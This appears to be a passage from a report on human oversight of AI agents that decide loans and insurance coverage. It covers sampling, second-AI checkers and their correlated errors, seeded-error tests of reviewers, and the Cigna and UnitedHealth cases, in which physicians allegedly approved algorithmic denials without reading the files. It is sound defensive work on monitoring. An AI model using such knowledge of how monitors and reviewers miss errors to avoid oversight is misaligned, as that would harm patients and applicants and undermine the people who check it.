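Checking a sample of decisions is a good way to measure an error rate, but it does little to protect the individuals affected by the errors. Suppose the insurer's staff check 5% of the agent's 1,600 daily approvals, or 80 cases, and 1% of all approvals are wrong. They have about a 55% chance of finding at least one wrong approval on a given day, and a 98% chance over five days. But on average they find fewer than one of the 16 wrong approvals the agent makes each day.

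The firm's response to an error therefore matters more than the size of the sample. If an officer finds one misread fortnightly payslip, correcting that file helps only one applicant, so the lender should also search for every other application with a fortnightly payslip and correct any with the same error.

The sample should be at least partly random, because staff who check only large or odd-looking cases will miss mistakes in ordinary ones. A lender could check 50 random refusals a week, plus every refusal where the applicant's deposits are well above the recorded income.

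### Loosening review in stages

Many firms will want to start with full review and relax it as they gain confidence. Hong Kong's banking regulator leaves room for this by asking for human control during the "early stage", and Utah wrote the stages into its agreement with Doctronic.

The firm should first decide what error rate it could accept. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 randomly chosen cases with no errors. If reviewers find one error, it needs about 475 cases in total, and if they find two, about 630. These numbers hold only if the reviewers catch every error, so a firm with careless reviewers will reduce its reviews too early.

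A plan to reduce reviews also needs a condition for increasing them again. Texas included one in its 2021 "gold card" law, which applies to doctors rather than AI. An insurer must exempt a doctor from prior authorization for a service if it approved at least 90% of that doctor's recent requests. It can withdraw the exemption if a physician reviews a random sample of 5 to 20 of the doctor's claims and finds that fewer than 90% met the criteria for approval.

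The Texas sample is too small to copy. A doctor whose claims meet the criteria 95% of the time would have about a 23% chance of losing the exemption on a sample of five, and an 8% chance on a sample of 20. An AI agent handles far more cases than a doctor, so a firm can test it on a much larger sample.

For example, a lender might check 100 random decisions a week and return to full review if it finds four or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, chance alone would trigger a full review in about one week in 50. If the rate jumped to 5%, the lender would have about a 74% chance of finding four or more errors in the first week. A new model version should also restart full review, regardless of the sample results.

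A firm can tighten review only if it still has people who can do the reviews. An insurer that has moved its clinicians to other work can't bring back full review immediately, and the clinicians who stayed may be out of practice. The FSB's final report lists workforce deskilling among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT. The insurer could keep a few clinicians reviewing complete cases every week and arrange in advance to borrow others.

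### Letting a second AI check the first

A second AI system can check every case at little cost. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB accepted in its draft that people can't follow agents' work continuously as their use spreads. The FSB expected firms to use AI that alerts staff when an agent performs badly or drifts outside its limits.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, reported in May 2026 that some of its members were experimenting with a similar approach, using AI to assess other AI systems. IOSCO calls this "AI as a judge". Where a law requires a human reviewer, a second AI system can only help that person, and these experiments don't mean that regulators will accept it as a substitute.

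The main weakness is that the two systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose the loan agent gets the income wrong in 50 of 1,000 files, and the checker normally catches 90% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's, about five wrong files remain. If instead 40 of the 50 errors come from one fortnightly payslip layout that the checker can't read either, it misses all 40, plus about one of the other ten, and about 41 wrong files remain.

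In its response to the draft, the consultancy MSP Advisory argued that the FSB had correctly identified where traditional controls fail, but had then relaxed them instead of redesigning them. It proposed "decorrelation as a design requirement", which means building the checker so that its errors are unrelated to the agent's.

Buying the checker from a different company helps somewhat, but models from different companies may have learned from similar data. Giving the checker different evidence is more reliable. A simple program that adds up the deposits in the applicant's account never reads the payslip, so it can't misread it. The lender should also run both systems on files with known errors and count the errors that both miss.

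Shared errors can also spread across an industry. Members of a UK forum of financial and technology firms warned in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that correlated errors might build up slowly and become visible only when someone compares firms. If ten lenders use the same document reader, all ten could refuse an applicant with an unusual payslip, and each would see only one ordinary refusal.

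### Whether people should review individual cases at all

Some firms and regulators now doubt that reviewing individual cases is the right goal. The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025 and published a summary in February. Participants thought agents challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. According to the Bank of England, members of the AI consortium also said in June that human review may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more "wargaming", in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected inputs to see how its system responds.

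These were the views of participants, not Bank policy. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that Bank of England and FSB executives considered human checks of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The executives wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process, as firms would have done before using the technology. Their doubts carry more weight because regulators don't save money when firms cut reviewers.

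The best argument for this view is that a reviewer sees one case at a time, while many AI errors are visible only as a pattern across cases. If an agent records too low an income for every applicant paid fortnightly, an officer looking at one file has little reason to question the figure, but an analyst comparing many files will find the fault quickly. Correcting the agent then helps everyone affected, including people whose files no officer would have opened. Managers may also test a system less carefully if they believe a reviewer will catch its mistakes.

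Legislators have mostly added requirements for human review, at least in health coverage, where states passed seven more laws in 2026. The FSB's final guidance also called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, The Express Tribune reported.

The strongest argument on this side is that good average results don't help the person whose case went wrong. An insurer could test its agent thoroughly, show a 1% error rate and still deny an operation to a patient who met all the criteria. A physician who reviews the file might prevent that. Requiring a physician also means the insurer pays for each denial it reviews, whereas software can issue thousands of doubtful denials for almost nothing.

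The two sides disagree less than it appears from the headlines, because they are often discussing different decisions. The regulators quoted in May were discussing generative AI in general, much of which drafts text and summarizes documents, while the state laws concern denials of medical care. The FSB's draft combined the two approaches for agents, favoring high-level oversight of their limits but still recommending human approval of transactions above a certain value.

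| Decision | What fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the spinal operation | A physician reviews each case | One patient's facts decide it, and most coverage laws require a clinician |
| Approve six sessions of therapy | Automatic approval with random checks | A mistake does little harm, and delay hurts the patient |
| Pay out the $8,000 | A loan officer approves payments above a threshold | The lender may not get the money back |
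| Block a suspicious card payment | Staff approve the rule | Nobody can review each payment in time |
| Answer an investor's question by chatbot | Testing and monitoring, if the regulator agrees | Clients expect immediate replies, as Hong Kong's regulator recognizes |
| Refuse the car loan | Testing and sampling, with review on request | Errors often follow a pattern, but some applicants need a person |

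The loan refusal is the hardest of these to place. An $8,000 loan matters a great deal to the applicant, but a lender that had officers read every refusal would probably give them too little time to do it well. The lender would do better to check income with separate software, review a sample of refusals and give officers enough time for the applicants who object. That would still fail applicants who are wrongly refused and don't object, so the refusal letter should show the monthly income the lender used. Someone who earns twice that amount will then see the mistake.

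Making a firm responsible for the whole process also works only if a particular person is accountable for it. The lender should name an executive who receives the sampling results every week and can suspend the agent without asking the team that built it. Otherwise the lender will have removed the loan officer's review without replacing it.

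## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An executive who is responsible for an AI system needs to know how many of its mistakes the reviewers catch. Signatures don't show this, because a physician's signature looks the same whether they read the whole file or none of it. Lawsuits against two large US health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, are about how much the people who signed actually decided.

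### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviewing them at 12 minutes each, the figure used earlier for the coverage agent, would have taken 60,000 hours.

The article, which drew on internal records and interviews with former employees, described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares each bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers that test or treatment. When the two didn't match, a doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file, often as part of a batch. One former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases each had handled, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

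Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests, in a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025). It added that the review happens only after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. Cigna (2025) also denied in its court filing that PxDx is an algorithm. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little for judging the checkpoint, which depends on what the doctors did.

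On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. Cigna's plans require a medical director to decide medical necessity, and Cigna had argued that it met this requirement because medical directors operate PxDx. The judge rejected a reading of that requirement that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, along with three plaintiffs whose bills, according to Cigna, never went through PxDx.

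The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, although Hilton describes the decision as a partial summary judgment. At that stage a court considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gave them until October 29 to ask to represent other patients as a class. The court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

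### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares the patient with about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

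The plaintiffs allege that the forecasts replaced physicians' judgment. Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is accurate, employees had a strong reason to agree with the software whatever the patient's file contained.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the main allegations. The company says that nH Predict only supports care and that qualified physicians make the coverage decisions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several state-law claims but kept the contract claims, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians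 would decide. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. As of September, the court had not certified a class.

Both cases now depend heavily on what the insurers promised in their plan documents, so an insurer should check its workflow against those documents as well as state law.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from this lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

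### What experiments have found

The clearest experiment on wrong AI advice was in effect a seeded-error test, in which researchers put known wrong recommendations among the cases. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results:

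| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. An insurer can't assume that hiring senior physicians will solve the problem.

Wrong AI advice also misleads reviewers who have had AI training. In a small randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians who had completed AI training six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who got only correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulation with 223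 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level achieved without AI.

The European Commission's research center ran the largest of these experiments, which is also the closest to lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money based on how well one of the chosen applicants had done in an earlier task. In the banking version, the applicants had received a small sum to invest and decided how much to pay back.

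Some professionals made their choices without AI. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those working without AI slightly favored women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

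But even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following it. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was "algorithm aversion", or too little trust in the AI, rather than automation bias. Some professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. A lender shouldn't treat every override as a success, because some will replace a correct recommendation with a worse one.

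In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A seeded-error test can provide some of that feedback.

There is less evidence on what helps reviewers catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had online volunteers choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's suggestions. Designs that made the volunteers think first, for instance by having them choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but the volunteers liked them less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

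One randomized trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is more reassuring. Physicians who had a chatbot's help wrote notes much like those of physicians who didn't, so they probably weren't copying its text. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in that text.

None of these experiments tested bank or insurance reviewers on real files. Gaudeul's professionals saw a short list of traits, with no payslip that could have exposed an error. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, far more than a decent agent would produce, and rare things are harder to spot. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Real reviewers may do worse than the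 radiologists because they see fewer errors, or better because they know the criteria and have a license at stake, so an insurer has to test its own reviewers.

### Why the override rate misleads

Many firms watch the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change or reject. Suppose the coverage agent proposes 400 denials a day and physicians override eight of them, or 2%. Any of the following could be true:

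| Wrong denials proposed per day | Share that physicians catch | Overrides per day | Wrong denials that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 16 | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 80 | 10% | 8 | 72 |

The override rate is the same in the table's first row, where a good agent works with attentive physicians, and in its last, where a poor agent works with physicians who barely check its recommendations. The table does not even include physicians who wrongly reject correct recommendations.

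Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. A fall from 4% to 2% after an update might mean that the agent has improved or that the physicians have begun to trust it too much. A sudden change is still worth investigating, as is a large difference between one physician's rate and that of colleagues with similar cases.

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter to the editor of The Business Times, suggests asking which risk a checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does. The letter cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, a cost high enough to justify testing the oversight directly.

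### Running a seeded-error test

For the coverage agent, a test could work like this:

1. Choose closed cases in which the patient clearly met the criteria, and have two clinicians confirm this independently.
2. Copy the files, change the identifying details and attach a wrong recommendation to deny.
3. Put a few copies a day into the normal queue, where they look like any other case.
4. Record whether the physician rejects the denial, and for what reason.
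5. Tell the physician the result soon after they decide.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as overlooking therapy notes on a page the software couldn't read. If they are all obvious, like a hip X-ray in a spinal file, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. For the loan agent, a good test file would contain a fortnightly payslip and an income figure that treats it as monthly.

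Suppose the insurer plants 60 errors over a month of 20 working days, or three a day among 400 real cases. Physicians catch 42 of them, or 70%. Because the sample is small, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 80% (a 95% confidence interval).

If 4% of the 400 proposed denials are wrong, the agent makes 16 such errors a day. At a 70% catch rate, physicians catch about 11 of them and miss about five. Across the whole interval, they miss between roughly three and seven. Five a day adds up to about 1,200 wrongful denials issued under physicians' names in a working year.

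The insurer doesn't know the 4% in advance but can estimate it. If physicians correctly override 11 real denials a day and catch 70% of errors, the agent is probably making about 11 ÷ 0.7, or 16, errors a day. This estimate is sound only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

The catch rate for each type of error is often more useful than the overall rate. Suppose 30 of the planted errors were visible in the agent's summary and physicians caught 28 of them (93%). The other 30 were visible only in the source records, and physicians caught 14 (47%). The overall rate is still 70%, but the physicians are evidently reading the summary and often skipping the records. The insurer should therefore examine the review screen and the time allowed before blaming them.

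A physician who rejected every denial would catch all 60 errors. The insurer should therefore also plant some correct denials and count how many the physicians overturn.

Sixty planted errors are too few to judge individual reviewers or to reliably detect some improvements in the catch rate. With 15 reviewers, each sees about four, and missing two of them is weak evidence of how well that person reviews. The insurer would need about 120 planted errors before introducing a new screen and another 120 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 85%.

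Sixty cases at 12 minutes each take 12 hours a month, less than 1% of the about 1,600 hours that the team spends on reviews.

### Keeping test cases away from real people

The test must not harm any patient or customer. The insurer should never attach a wrong recommendation to a live request and rely on someone to intercept it later. If the physician missed the error and no one intercepted it, the insurer would deny a patient an operation because of the test.

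Closed or invented cases avoid this danger, but only if the software stops them from triggering real actions. Each test case needs a marker that the approval gate can read and the reviewer can't see. The gate should block any letter, payment or instruction to another agent from a marked case. If the physician asks for more information, the request should go to the person running the test instead of a real surgeon's office. In lending, a test application must not trigger a credit check, and a test money laundering alert must never lead to a report to the Treasury.

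Test cases also take reviewers' time away from real patients. The insurer should schedule extra staff to cover the 12 hours, keep test cases out of the urgent queue and stop the test if a backlog forms. It should also exclude test cases from the figures it reports to regulators, such as the percentage of denials aided by AI, which Washington collects annually.

Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Airports have for years used software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that they were tests. Each reviewer would see so few test cases that punishing them for missing one planted error would be unfair. It would also encourage them to hunt for test cases instead of reading files. The insurer should ask reviewers afterwards which cases they suspected, because a test that everyone can recognize measures very little.

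### Second reviews, review times and appeals

A seeded-error test covers only the errors that someone thought to plant. To find others, a second qualified reviewer can decide a random sample of real cases again. This reviewer needs to work without seeing the first decision or the AI's recommendation, because seeing either may lead them to repeat it.

This method needs a large sample. In the example, about five of the 389 denials that physicians confirm each day (just over 1%) are wrong, so a sample of 100 would have only about a 70% chance of including at least one. Disagreement between reviewers also doesn't prove an error. In Utah's prescription pilot, the second physician mostly disagreed with the first. A third clinician should settle such cases. If the third clinician finds that a denial was wrong, the insurer must reverse it and tell the patient at once.

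Review times are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a physician who spends 12 minutes on a case may not have spent them reading the file. An insurer should count the denials that physicians confirmed very quickly or without opening the source records, because an average review time can hide them. If it gives reviewers a scorecard, it shouldn't give them credit for speed.

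Appeals reveal some errors, but few patients file them. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients appealed only about 12% of those denials. More than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed about one denial in ten. Nobody knows how many of the others they should have reversed. Some reversals were also based on evidence that the first reviewer didn't have.

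An internal appeal can also repeat the original mistake. ProPublica describes a patient whom Cigna refused to reimburse for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Insurers should count external reversals separately from internal ones, and their blind second reviews should include denials that nobody appealed.

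### The file an examiner should find

The discovery order against UnitedHealth shows what a court may want to see. The company must produce its policies and training materials for these claims, documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and records of its AI review board's oversight. It must also produce performance reviews and pay data for the medical directors and care coordinators involved. The court did not require the source code.

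Some of the records go back to January 2017, although UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019. The court wanted to allow a comparison of the company's practices before and after it adopted nH Predict. An insurer should therefore save its current denial rates, review times and staff targets before it introduces an agent.

From January 2027, Colorado's law on AI in health coverage requires insurers to keep audit logs and model-governance records for their AI systems. Insurers must also periodically review the systems' performance, use and outcomes. The law doesn't expressly require insurers to test the reviewing physicians, but an insurer can hardly assess outcomes without knowing how many errors those physicians catch.

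| Document | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the workflow, with the legal rule and plan terms for each step | The insurer decided where a person must act, and why | That the software follows the map |
| Tests of the approval gate | No denial can go out without a recorded decision | That the decisions are good |
| Reviewers' licenses, specialties and training | Qualified people made the decisions | That they used their knowledge |
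| Dated copies of the reviewer's screen | The evidence was available to them | That they read it |
| Decision log | Who decided each case, when, and which pages they opened | That they understood the pages |
| Staffing calculation and measured review times | Reviewers had enough time | That they used it well |
| Reviewers' targets, scorecards and pay terms | Nothing rewards speed or agreement with the AI | That managers apply no informal pressure |
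| Seeded-error test plan and results | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How they do on kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Blind second reviews and appeal results | Which real errors got through | The total number, unless the sample is large |
| Record of faults found and corrections made | The insurer acts on what it learns | That every correction worked, unless it tested again |

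A lender's file would look much the same, with loan officers' authority to lend in place of medical licenses.

A written catch rate of 70% might help someone who sues, because the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about its oversight of nH Predict. But an insurer with no test results would have little besides signatures to show that its physicians review anything. If the insurer found that physicians caught only 47% of the errors in source records, redesigned the screen and then measured 80%, the file should contain both results and the date of the change.
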